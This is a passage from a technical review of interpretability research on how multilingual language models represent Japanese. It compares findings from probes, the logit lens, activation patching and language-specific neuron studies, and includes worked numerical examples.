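Kim and Lee also report that Chinese is most separable at layer 5.2 on average, compared with layer 2.5 for Spanish and German, and attribute this partly to typology. That would matter for Japanese, which they didn't test. But the delay also varies by model, which grammar can't explain. At layer 1, the probe identifies Chinese with 99.5% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 76.2% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 65.0% in OpenR1-7B. A shortage of Chinese text doesn't explain the gap either, since the two models with lower scores were trained on more of it. Where scores are near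 100%, tiny differences determine which layer counts as the peak.

The paper's summary gives an average accuracy of 99.8% for decoding language identity, but its detailed results show averages between 85.5% and 96.2% for individual models. Language identity also doesn't always stay easy to decode in later layers. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy on Chinese falls from 96.9% at layer 1 to 59.2% at the last layer.

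They also argue that the directions the probes find reflect training data rather than script. They matched each vocabulary token to the language direction it most resembled. Of the tokens matched to Chinese, 16.4% were Chinese in models trained on a lot of Chinese, compared with 3.9% in models trained mainly on English. However, even random matching would give a higher percentage for a vocabulary built for Chinese, because more of its tokens are Chinese. Until the comparison corrects for this, it can't support a conclusion about the layers.

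### Are early layers language-specific or language-agnostic?

*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling a model's output language, covers 32 languages including Japanese. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, its probes identify the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. The vectors that represent the languages become steadily less similar with depth and are furthest apart in layers 22 to 32. The paper concludes that early layers encode language-agnostic features.

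Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, reach the opposite conclusion about Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. They find that language-specific information is most dominant in the early layers. Because they applied several measures to the same layers, their results also show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
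|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for language (F1, %) | 94.2 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier for language (F1, %) | 83.7 | 55.3 | 71.7 |
| Cosine similarity between translations | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.38 |

The languages are almost indistinguishable by cosine similarity in the middle layer, but the linear probe's accuracy barely drops there. The probe can give a large weight to the few directions that separate languages and ignore the rest. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns a sentence the language of the sentences around it, counts every direction.

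Lopo and colleagues found a more extreme case in LaBSE, a model trained to give translations similar vectors. In its last layer, the nearest-neighbour classifier scores 3.9%, because a sentence's neighbours are mostly its translations into other languages, but the linear probe still scores 70.9%. A model can therefore align meaning strongly across languages and still keep a good deal of information about which language a sentence is in.

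Some of the disagreement comes from authors describing the same curve differently. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) compares English with five languages, including Japanese, in Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B. Similarity rises sharply in the early layers, stays stable in the middle and falls at the end. The paper describes the early layers as aligning languages in a shared semantic space, but one could equally call them language-specific, because similarity is low where they begin. The paper uses raw cosine similarity averaged over tokens, which massive activations and sentence length can inflate.

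The evidence in *CLaS-Bench* that early layers are language-agnostic is weak. A probe that passes 99% accuracy at layer 14 could already have scored 98% at layer 1. Languages with similar vectors can still be easy to tell apart, because a small difference is enough if each language's hidden states vary little in that direction. The paper's interventions are also evidence against the claim. Adding a small language offset in an early layer controls the output language well, so later layers must respond to language information that is already present in early layers.

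The results also differ between models. Bayazit and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each language's hidden states at every layer, then calculated how likely a new hidden state was to belong to each language. The probability of the most likely language drops sharply in the early layers of Llama-2 and Aya-23, a multilingual model from Cohere, and recovers in later layers. In Apertus-8B, an openly developed model that is more multilingual, it stays low until the late layers. In OLMo-2, which was trained mostly on English, it is high in almost every layer and was already high at the earliest training checkpoint they examined.

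The measure and prompts were the same for all four models, so the differences must come from the models. The results can't show whether Japanese follows the same pattern, because Bayazit and colleagues include it in one of their language sets but give no separate score for it. A high probability for one language also doesn't mean that it is the right language.

Early layers in most of these models contain enough information to identify the language. The same layer can also bring translations closer together.

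### Grammar probes in multilingual BERT

In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) looked for shared grammar in multilingual BERT, an older 12-layer model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a probe to find directions in which the distance between two words' representations matches the number of grammatical links between the words. The probe worked best at layers 7 and 8.

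The probe recovered 76.8% of links on average over 11 languages when trained and tested on the same language, and 70.4% when trained only on the other ten. Japanese was not among the 11, but Chinese had the largest drop, from 66.3% to 51.3%. A simple rule that links each word to the next gets 44.2% in Chinese, so little of the shared structure carried over to Chinese.

Chi and colleagues also tested a version of the model that kept the token vectors but replaced the trained layers with random ones, and it averaged 52.9%. A similar baseline for language identity would show how much a probe can recover from the tokens alone, but neither Martins and Dunn nor Kim and Lee report one.

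In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) trained probes to tell a verb's subject from its object. At layer 10, a probe trained on one language was right 82.6% of the time on others, compared with 50% for guessing. Some language-specific grammar also carried over. Basque marks the subject of a verb with no object, as in "the lawyer laughed", the way it marks objects. Probes trained on Basque and other languages that do this were more likely to classify such subjects as objects, even in other languages.

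These results show that grammatical information is arranged similarly across languages, but not that the model uses that information. Testing whether it does requires changing the hidden states, as Elazar and colleagues did in English BERT. More recent studies test whether an intervention developed in one language also works in another.

### Recognising Japanese and producing it

*CLaS-Bench* shows that a probe may identify Japanese accurately even when its direction is not effective at making the model answer in Japanese. It compares two methods, using questions in all 32 of its languages. One adds the weight vector of a Japanese probe to the hidden states. The other adds the difference between the average Japanese hidden state and the average for the source language. At layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the probes are over 99% accurate, adding the probe's weight vector produced Japanese answers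 only 22.5% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the difference between averages. In Aya-Expanse-8B, the figures were 9.9% and 96.0%.

A probe can choose a poor direction for control because it looks for reliable differences rather than large ones. Suppose Japanese and English differ by 10 on one axis, where each language has a standard deviation of 10, and by 1 on another, where the standard deviation is 0.1. If the two axes vary independently, the best linear separator weights each one by the difference divided by the variance:

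first axis: 10 / 10² = 0.1

second axis: 1 / 0.1² = 100

The probe's direction lies almost entirely along the second axis, although the languages differ mostly along the first. If later layers use the first axis to choose the output language, adding the probe's direction will barely change that choice. The benchmark also tested a method that uses this formula directly, and Llama-3.1-8B produced Japanese only 9.4% of the time.

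The probe's direction worked much better for Chinese (92.3%) than for Korean (26.0%) in the same model. It did even worse for Greek (4.8%) and Arabic (7.9%), so these results do not show that Japanese and Korean share a channel because of their grammar.

High probe accuracy for Japanese means that a flat boundary separates Japanese hidden states from the others. This is good evidence for a separate channel if "channel" means a region of the hidden-state space. However, Spanish and Portuguese pass similar tests, so this kind of separation doesn't depend on a language being distant from English. Accuracy also can't show whether Japanese is more separate than German when both are close to 100%, and it can be high even if the model has no units or computations reserved for Japanese.

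## Which language the middle layers resemble when the model handles Japanese

The logit lens applies a model's output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers to show which words they resemble. It needs no training, unlike a probe, which finds language identity because it was trained to detect it. When a model handles Japanese, the words the lens shows may be English, Japanese or a mixture, and the main influence seems to be how much Japanese the model's training text contains.

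### Reading a word from each layer

In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked models to translate French words into Japanese. The prompt lists four French words with their translations and ends with *Français: "musique" - 日本語: "*, where 日本語 means "Japanese". The model should continue with 音楽 (*ongaku*, "music").

It predicts that continuation from the hidden state of the last token, here the opening quotation mark. Normally this hidden state reaches the output layer only after the last layer. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the output layer after every layer ℓ:

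p(ℓ) = softmax( U · norm(h(ℓ)) )

Here norm is the rescaling that the model always applies before its output layer, and U is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying by U gives each token a score, which is higher when the hidden state lines up more closely with that token's row. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

A toy version has two output tokens and three numbers in each hidden state, and leaves out the rescaling. The row for *music* is (−1, 3, 0) and the row for 音楽 is (1, 1, 0). The first number stands for language, the second stands for meaning, and the third is zero in both rows.

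| Layer | Hidden state | Score for *music* | Score for 音楽 | Probability of *music* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Middle | (0, 2, 5) | 6 | 2 | 98% |
| Late | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 6 | 2% |

The lens shows no preference in the early layer, *music* in the middle layer, and 音楽 in the late layer. But the middle hidden state has a 0 for language, so it doesn't favor English. *Music* scores higher there only because its row has the larger number for meaning.

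### Does Llama 2 translate into English?

Real models show the same sequence. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to Llama 2, a family of Meta models trained on text that is about 90% English. They worked mainly with 139 Chinese words that, like their English equivalents, are single tokens. They repeated the tests in German, French and Russian, but not Japanese. When the model translates French *fleur* into Chinese 花, the lens shows "flower" in the middle layers.

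In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the predictions are close to random up to layer 40. The English version of the right word leads from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word leads in the last ten layers. The two smaller versions show the same pattern.

The model may translate the input into English, work on it in English and translate the answer back. Wendler and colleagues prefer another explanation, in which the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language. In their view, English words lie closest to those concepts because English dominates the training text, as *music* does in the toy model. To support this, they measured how closely hidden states align with the output tokens in general. Up to about layer 70, the alignment is only around 20% of the value for a typical token, so most of the hidden state is something other than a prediction of the next word.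 This is consistent with a concept space, but later layers could still rely on the small English-like part.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that the middle layers are centred on English. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the lens readings. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. They also tried to push sentences towards a topic by adding a vector to the hidden states. Vectors made from English sentences worked better than those made from sentences in the output language.

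If the concept space were neutral, the language of the vectors shouldn't matter much. However, a concept space that leans towards English would produce the same advantage, and so would cleaner English vectors in models that know English best. The first reading also doesn't easily explain how models handle function words. In Aya-23-35B and Llama-3.1-70B, nouns and verbs often appear in English first, but prepositions and articles rarely do. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) finds that the English words can already follow the target language's word order, so the middle layers aren't producing an ordinary English sentence.

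A more recent experiment also complicates the concept interpretation. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. In prompts that the model translates badly, they replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer with that from a prompt it translates well. At layers 15 and 16, a hidden state from a prompt that asked for English switched the output to English, whether or not the two prompts contained the same sentence. The choice of sentence mattered only from layer 17 onward. Most switches to languages other than English began at layers 22 to 24. Two other models showed the same order.

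Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model first adopts English by default, then adds the content, and finally settles on the output language. In the toy model, English could never come before the content, because *music* leads only on meaning. Their result therefore suggests a separate English signal. But the hidden states they copied came from prompts for English output, so the signal could reflect the requested language rather than a default.

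### Three models with different amounts of Japanese

If training text determines the language of the middle layers, a model with more Japanese in its training should show more Japanese there. Zhong and colleagues tested this with three models, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers:

| Model | Training text | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2,000 billion tokens | 89.7% | 0.1% |
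| Swallow | Llama 2, plus 100 billion tokens | 10% of the addition | 90% of the addition |
| LLM-jp v2.0 | 300 billion tokens, from scratch | 50% | 50% |

Japanese makes up a smaller share of Swallow's training text than the table suggests. It is only about 4% of the total when Llama 2's training text is included, though the Japanese text came last.

The test used 166 words that Japanese and Chinese write differently, such as 原則 and 原则 ("principle"), with English and French translations. The models had to translate words, repeat them, and fill in a missing word from its description, such as "the art of sound that can be heard".

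When both the description and the answer are in Japanese, Llama 2's middle layers assign more probability to the English word than to the Japanese one. Swallow's middle layers assign noticeable probability to both, usually more to English. In LLM-jp's middle layers, Japanese dominates and English is almost absent. The readings for "musique" follow the same pattern.

*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to models specialised in Chinese, French and Arabic, and to a newer LLM-jp trained on 45.8% English and 48.6% Japanese data. In most models trained on a balanced mix, the middle layers again resembled the model's specialised language more than English. In most models adapted from an English-centred one, they still resembled English more. The middle layers of the French model Lucie sometimes matched English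 words more closely than French ones, but many of those English words are also French words.

The mixture also depends on the task. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?*, kept English as the source language and changed the target from English to French, Chinese and finally Japanese. At each step, Japanese became more probable in the middle layers of Swallow and LLM-jp, and English less probable. Changing the source in the same way, with Japanese as the target, had a similar effect. In the extended study, the source language influenced the earlier middle layers and the target language the later ones. LLM-jp tends to pass from one language to the next, whereas Swallow mixes them. When translating French *préparation* into Chinese 准备, LLM-jp goes through the Japanese word 準備, Llama 2 through the English token "prepar",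 and Swallow through both.

The 2024 paper reports one exception. Japanese was more probable when Swallow translated Chinese into French than when it translated French into Chinese, even though Chinese, the target language in the second case, is closer to Japanese. Zhong and colleagues suspected that stray French–Chinese word pairs in the training text were the cause. The later finding about source languages offers a simpler explanation, since Chinese is the source in the first case.

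Japanese can therefore act as an intermediate language for Chinese, much as English does for French. The reason is more likely to be shared characters and vocabulary than grammar, because translating single words involves no word order, and Chinese orders subject, verb and object more like English than like Japanese. Korean would be the obvious check, but these tests leave it out.

The comparison between models has a weakness, because their vocabularies differ as well as their training text. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, Swallow 43,176 and LLM-jp 96,867. A Japanese word may need several tokens, so Zhong and colleagues multiply probabilities read at the same layer:

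P(音楽) = P(音) · P(楽 | 音)

The method multiplies the probabilities of a word's tokens, so a word with two tokens at 0.5 each gets only 0.25. Llama 2 has no single token for many kanji and splits each of them into three bytes. A word of two such kanji therefore has six factors, which multiply to 0.26 even at 0.8 each, while a single-token English word at 0.8 stays at 0.8. This exaggerates the advantage of English in Llama 2. The method also has a bias toward Japanese, because it supplies the correct first token before scoring the second, so the prompt already contains part of the Japanese answer.

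Wendler and colleagues noticed a related effect when the model had to repeat a word. In Chinese, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word, or even faster, whereas in the other languages the English word's probability rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. Some of the apparent detour through English may therefore occur because the other language lacks a suitable token.

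Zhong and colleagues also measured how Swallow's hidden states change between the English-like stage at layer 26 and the final output at layer 40, averaging the difference over 30 word pairs that are single tokens in Swallow. Adding this average at layer 26 turned the top predictions from English words into Japanese ones, and most of the change was in a few dimensions. As with the offsets between language centroids, one vector changes the language of many words while preserving their meaning.

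### Questions about "our country"

If the middle layers of a model favour English, they might also favour American answers. To test this, Zhong and colleagues wrote 49 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "The highest mountain in our country is _". They asked each model about the United States in English and about Japan in Japanese, and recorded its two answers. They then asked in Japanese about "our country" and tracked the probability of both answers.

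When the question is in Japanese, Llama 2 favours the American answer through most of its middle layers, and the Japanese answer catches up only near the end. For example, when asked for the official language of "our country", the model answers 英語 ("English"). Swallow and LLM-jp favour the Japanese answers from earlier layers. All three models favour the American answers when the question is in English.

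These results can't separate culture from language, because the American answer is in English and the Japanese answer is in Japanese. If a middle layer already represented Mount Fuji as the answer, but in a form that resembled the English word "Fuji", this would not raise the probability of 富士山.

An example in the shorter 2025 paper shows that this can happen. The prompt is a question in Japanese about which month the school year begins in Japan. The correct answer is April. The table lists the top prediction at every second layer from layer 20.

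| Layer | Llama 2 | Swallow | LLM-jp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | month | school | 1 |
| 22 | school | school | 八 ("eight") |
| 24 | school | 学期 ("school term") | 八 |
| 26 | September | September | 月 ("month") |
| 28 | September | 学期 | 月 |
| 30 | September | 学期 | 始 ("begin") |
| 32 | April | 学期 | 始 |
| 34 | April | April | 四月 ("April") |
| 36 | nine | 九 ("nine") | 始 |
| 38 | 四 ("four") | 四 | 4 |
| Output | 四 | 四 | 四月 |

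In Llama 2, "April" is the top prediction at layers 32 and 34, so the model reaches the correct answer for Japan while its predictions are still in English. Zhong and colleagues write instead that it reaches this answer only in the later layers, where Japanese takes over. "September", the usual American answer, also appears in Swallow. LLM-jp shows no English, but it doesn't settle on April any earlier than Llama 2. One question can't establish a general pattern, but this one shows that an English word in the middle layers doesn't have to come with an American answer.

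### Japanese tokens or Chinese ones?

The language of a prediction is harder to identify in newer models. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) applied the lens to Qwen3 8B, its Swallow version with extra Japanese training, and CAT-Thinking, a further version trained to write out its reasoning in Japanese. On English science questions, Qwen3 shifts to English tokens earlier than the other two. Swallow and CAT-Thinking follow similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow shifts to English and CAT-Thinking shifts away from it.

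Jinnai could only classify tokens as English or non-English, because Japanese and Chinese share so many characters. On visual inspection, CAT-Thinking's predictions looked mostly Japanese from the early layers, while the other two models showed a lot of Chinese. But the lens was applied only at the position where the model predicts the first token of its reasoning. CAT-Thinking begins 99.6% of its reasoning on these questions by asking whether it is permitted to solve them, so its results may reflect little more than how it starts a stock phrase.

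Shared characters also matter for a study of Aya-23-8B, a 32-layer model whose balanced multilingual training mix includes Japanese. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) uses 54 word-translation tasks across 13 languages. When Aya-23 translates from English into Chinese, Japanese words appear at layers 20 to 27 along with words from other languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, English dominates until Chinese takes over in the final layers. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, a Llama 2 model with extra Chinese training, mostly Chinese words appear throughout.

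Trinley and colleagues conclude that Aya-23 draws on typologically related languages rather than a single pivot. English is still the strongest language in its middle layers, and the others appear alongside it. As with LLM-jp, shared vocabulary and script are a more likely link between Japanese and Chinese than typology. Some of the words counted as Japanese may even be Chinese, since Trinley and colleagues expect a little overlap between their Japanese and Chinese word lists.

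Across all the tasks, the output language affected the readings more than the input language did. The output language made a significant difference for 12 of the 13 languages, and the input language did for 7. This is unsurprising, because the method reads predictions of the next word.

### Neurons for mixed-language text

Trinley and colleagues also looked at individual neurons, using sentences that mix two languages. They replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the words in French and Chinese sentences with English, Spanish, Italian, Japanese or Korean ones. They translated the words one at a time by machine, so many of the sentences are unnatural.

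For each language pair, Trinley and colleagues picked the 1,000 neurons in Aya-23 whose activity best distinguished the mixed text from other text. Most are in layers 27 to 31, with a sharp peak in the last layer. Earlier studies of other models found language-specific neurons in both the first and the last layers. Trinley and colleagues caution that the neurons they found are better called "code-mixing neurons", because the test separated mixed text from unmixed text rather than one language from another.

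The overlaps between these sets are more informative about Japanese. A French-based pair and a Chinese-based pair share about 83 of their 1,000 neurons on average, but 396 when both contain Japanese words and 411 when both contain Korean words. Trinley and colleagues attribute this to historical contact between the languages. Script is a simpler explanation, because kana and Hangul stand out in both French and Chinese sentences, whereas English, Spanish and Italian words use the same alphabet as French. Some of these neurons may just detect kana, which would make them dedicated units but not evidence that the model processes Japanese grammar separately.

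A second method compared the sets of neurons that are most often active. It used Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number of distinct neurons across both. In Aya-23, French-based pairs overlapped slightly more than Chinese-based pairs, by 0.006 on average. The first method gave the opposite result, with 332 shared neurons for Chinese-based pairs and 138 for French-based pairs. Neither result supports a firm conclusion about how the surrounding language affects the neurons.

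### What the lens leaves out

The lens's main limitation is that it can miss differences between hidden states, such as a difference in the toy model's third number. If the middle hidden state is (0, 2, 5) for a Japanese prompt and (0, 2, −5) for an English one, the lens gives *music* a probability of 98% in both cases, although the two prompts occupy separate regions and later layers could treat them differently. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* found that Japanese doesn't fully merge with English in the middle layers of LLaMA3-8B, and English-like predictions are compatible with that finding.

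The lens is also unreliable in early layers, because training doesn't fit their hidden states to the output layer. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose a script, uses the lens only on the last ten layers. It treats the readings as evidence of what is decodable, not of what causes the output. Probes find plenty of language information in the early layers of other models, so near-random lens predictions in the first half of Llama 2 don't mean that this information is missing there.

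A modified version, the tuned lens, first applies a learned correction to each hidden state to make it resemble the final one. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because the final prediction is in the target language, so the correction could remove the detour they were looking for. Bayazit and colleagues compared both lenses with their own method, which is based on each language's cluster, on the same hidden states. The original lens gave English much more weight than the tuned lens and the cluster method, which both favoured the language of the task. The cluster method and the original lens also disagreed throughout the training of OLMo-2 and Apertus. The comparison can't show which method is right, because no one can observe the true language of a hidden state.

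Some differences between models do appear with the original lens alone. Bayazit and colleagues found that in translations that involve no English, Llama 2 gives English words a high probability, Aya-23 a lower one, and the more multilingual Apertus the lowest. These translations don't include Japanese, but the order fits the results for Llama 2, Swallow and LLM-jp.

Most of these experiments read the hidden state just before the model produces a word. They provide little evidence about how a model identifies who did what in a Japanese sentence, because the information from the particles *ga* or *o* that the model uses at later tokens may never appear as a next-word prediction.

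## Neurons that respond to Japanese more than to other languages

The logit lens shows which words a hidden state resembles, but not which neurons caused the resemblance. Other researchers record every neuron's activation while a model processes text in several languages, and look for neurons that behave differently on one of them. These are called language-specific neurons, and they would count as a separate channel if that means a set of dedicated neurons. Several models have them for Japanese, but not clearly more than for French, and many of the Japanese ones also respond to Chinese.

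### Two ways to find them

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a score that later studies still use as a baseline. They count a neuron as active on a token when its activation is above zero. Let p(k) be the share of tokens in language k on which the neuron is active. Dividing each p(k) by the total for all languages gives q(k), so that the values add up to 1. The score is the entropy of these values, known as language activation probability entropy:

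LAPE = − Σ q(k) · ln q(k)

LAPE is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated in one language, and highest when the neuron is equally active in all of them. Here it is for three invented neurons and seven languages, the number that Tang and colleagues used:

| Neuron | Active on Japanese | Active on Chinese | Active on each of five others | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Japanese | 60% | 2% | 2% | 0.75 |
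| Japanese and Chinese | 60% | 60% | 2% | 1.03 |
| All languages | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.95 |

For the first neuron, the probabilities add up to 0.72, so q is 0.6/0.72 = 0.83 for Japanese and 0.028 for each of the other six languages. Japanese contributes 0.15 to the entropy, and the other six together contribute 0.60.

Dividing by the total removes information about how active a neuron is overall. A neuron that is active on only 0.6% of Japanese tokens and 0.02% of the rest also scores 0.75. Tang and colleagues therefore ignore neurons that aren't often active in at least one language. In Llama 2 70B, the cut-off is 51.5% of tokens. They then keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores.

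Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, rank texts by a neuron's average activation over all the tokens of each text. They use 500 texts in each of six languages. If the 500 Japanese texts rank highest, the neuron gets an average precision of 1, and the score falls as texts in other languages rank among them. They keep the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, because a neuron whose activation is always lower on Japanese texts identifies them just as well.

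The two methods can disagree completely. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every Japanese token and 3 on every other token. It separates Japanese from the other languages perfectly, so its average precision is 1. But it is active on every token, so its LAPE is 1.95, the worst possible score.

### What the 2024 studies found

In Llama 2 70B, Tang and colleagues identified about 23,000 language-specific neurons out of 2.29 million. Only 836 are for English. The other six languages have between about 5,000 and 6,200 each, with 5,216 for Japanese, 6,082 for French and 6,154 for Spanish. Japanese has fewer than French despite being further from English, which is evidence against the idea that more distant languages need more neurons of their own.

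The neurons are concentrated in the model's early and late layers. The second of its 80 layers contains about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 contain about 100 each, and the last four contain more than 1,000 each. Kojima and colleagues found a similar concentration in the first and last few layers of eight models from the XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2 families. *How Do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also studies language-specific neurons, and argues that the middle layers reason in English.

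The layer counts that Tang and colleagues publish for each language reveal a difference between Japanese and French:

| Share of a language's neurons in Llama 2 70B | Japanese | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two and last four layers | 51% | 50% | 34% |
| Layers 54 to 70 | 14% | 15% | 35% |

Japanese and Chinese neurons are more often right next to the input and output, where a model deals with individual tokens. Neurons that handle particular characters would produce this pattern. Grammar is a less natural explanation, because Chinese word order is closer to French than to Japanese. But about 17% of the Japanese neurons are in the middle third of the model.

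Tang and colleagues tested the Japanese neurons by setting their activations to zero and having GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. The rating for Japanese fell from 2.86 to 1.84, whereas it was 2.99 when they switched off random neurons instead. But ratings also fell for Chinese (4.30 to 3.21), Indonesian (4.16 to 3.37) and French (4.19 to 3.69). The Japanese rating had less room to fall, since the model's Japanese was already poor.

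### How much do Japanese and Chinese share?

According to Tang and colleagues, about 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons are the same, probably because the languages share characters. Kojima and colleagues report an overlap of less than 5% for every pair of languages in XGLM-564M, their smallest XGLM model. In that model, Japanese and Chinese share 27 of the 2,000 neurons chosen for each language, fewer than Japanese and Spanish (77). Two sets of 2,000 neurons chosen at random from the whole model would share about 18.

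Much of this disagreement could come from the selection methods. Kojima and colleagues treat Chinese texts as negative examples when they look for Japanese neurons, so a neuron that responds equally to both languages gets an average precision of about 0.5 and ranks below neurons that respond only to Japanese. A low overlap is therefore partly a result of the method. LAPE also favours single-language neurons, but a two-language neuron can still score low enough to be among the 1% it selects.

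Another experiment by Kojima and colleagues shows how close Japanese and Chinese are in Llama 2 7B. They asked the model to translate English sentences into Japanese while setting another language's neurons to their typical values for text in that language. German, French and Spanish neurons switched the output to their own language at most 3% of the time. Chinese neurons did so 96% of the time, and the Chinese translations were reasonable, with a BLEU score of 14.9. When the prompt asked for German, the same Chinese neurons produced Chinese only 2% of the time.

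### Separating single-language from multi-language neurons

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) handles shared neurons explicitly. It compares the full range of a neuron's activations in each language, not just how often they are above zero. For two languages, it measures the area that their activation distributions have in common:

overlap(k, m) = ∫ min( f(k, x), f(m, x) ) dx

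Here f(k, x) is how common the activation value x is in language k. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. For each neuron, the method splits the seven languages into two groups whose activation distributions overlap as little as possible. It keeps the neuron if every pair of languages from opposite groups has an overlap below a threshold, which is about 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller group is the neuron's language set. A neuron is single-language if its set has one member and multi-language if it has more.

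The invented neuron with activations of 5 and 3 would count as a Japanese neuron under this method. A neuron active on both Japanese and Chinese would go into a joint group rather than appearing in two separate lists. In Llama-3.1-8B, the counts are:

| Language | Single-language neurons | Multi-language neurons | Multi-language share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 27 | 376 | 93% |
| Japanese | 247 | 371 | 60% |
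| Vietnamese | 199 | 148 | 43% |
| English | 188 | 76 | 29% |
| Spanish | 616 | 220 | 26% |
| French | 780 | 198 | 20% |
| Indonesian | 915 | 84 | 8% |

Almost no neurons are linked to Chinese alone. The largest group linked to Chinese is shared only with Japanese. It contains 232 neurons, or 58% of all those linked to Chinese and 38% of those linked to Japanese. The Chinese–Japanese group is also the largest shared group in Aya-23-8B, with 355 neurons.

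Shared characters, which the paper suggests as an explanation, can't account for all the overlap between languages, because another 78 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B respond to Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese, and Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet. The comparison again leaves out Korean.

Japanese has neurons of its own by this measure, but fewer than a third as many as French. The number of single-language neurons doesn't follow distance from English in any simple way. Indonesian has the most, although it uses the Latin alphabet and has the same basic word order as English. French and Spanish have hundreds each, even though a language with a close relative in the set might be expected to have few.

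Of the 2,972 single-language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, about 85% are in the last third of the layers and 6% are in the first third. LAPE gives a similarly uneven result for this model, so the method isn't the cause. Because most of the known language-specific neurons are in late layers, they can influence how the model produces a language, but they are less informative about how it interprets one.

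### Replacing activations instead of zeroing them

To switch off a neuron, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* replaces each activation with the neuron's average over the other languages instead of setting it to zero. Zero makes sense for a neuron that is positive on Japanese and close to zero otherwise, but it works badly for a neuron that is negative on one language and positive on the others, because zero may be a normal value for the first language.

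Replacing the 247 single-language Japanese neurons in this way raises the model's prediction loss on Japanese Wikipedia text by 1.60, so the probability it gives to the correct next token falls to about a fifth of its original value, on a geometric average. Moving the same number of random neurons in the same layers by an equivalent amount raises the loss by only 0.01. Across all seven languages, replacing a language's single-language neurons raises the loss on other languages by 0.006 on average. These results are much stronger evidence of dedicated units than selectivity alone.

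Other languages show similar effects, however. The loss rises by 1.47 for English, 1.21 for French and 1.84 for Spanish. On grade-school maths problems, the intervention lowers accuracy by 15.2 percentage points in Japanese, 12.0 in English and 11.6 in French. This model normally uses dedicated units to process a language, whether or not that language is distant.

Replacing the 232 neurons that Chinese and Japanese share raises the loss by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese, so the model relies on both these shared neurons and Japanese-only ones to process Japanese. Replacing LAPE's larger set of 871 Japanese neurons raises the Japanese loss by 2.17, more than replacing the 247 Japanese-only neurons does, because the larger set includes neurons that Chinese also uses.

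LAPE misses most of the English neurons found by the newer method, because 70% of them have a negative average on English text. For Japanese, the figure is only 2%. But the English neurons also affect whether the model can switch from English to Japanese. When the experimenters tried to make the model continue English text in Japanese, adjusting the English neurons with negative averages worked 71% of the time, compared with 49% for those with positive averages and 6% for LAPE's neurons. Producing Japanese seems to require suppressing English as well as activating Japanese.

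### Neurons that move a hidden state between languages

Selectivity measures when a neuron is active, but not how it changes the hidden state. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue test this effect by checking whether a neuron's contribution, its activation a multiplied by its output weights v, moves a hidden state towards a chosen target.

They begin with h, the hidden state just before the MLP, with the layer's attention output already included. They measure its cosine similarity to the target C, add the neuron's contribution, and measure again. The score is the average change over 1,000 sentences:

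score = average of [ cos(h + a·v, C) − cos(h, C) ]

Suppose the hidden state h is (−3, 4) and the target is (0, 5), so their cosine similarity is 0.80. A neuron with an activation of 2 and output weights of (1, 0) adds (2, 0), which changes the hidden state to (−1, 4). The similarity rises to 0.97, so the neuron scores 0.17 for this sentence. A neuron that lowered the similarity would get a negative score.

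Tezuka and Inoue look for two types of neurons in their 32-layer models. Type-1 neurons move hidden states from a language's own region towards the shared space, and the search for them covers layers 1 to 20. Type-2 neurons move them back towards the language's region, and the search covers layers 21 to 32. For each language, Tezuka and Inoue keep the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type, about 0.2% of the model's neurons.

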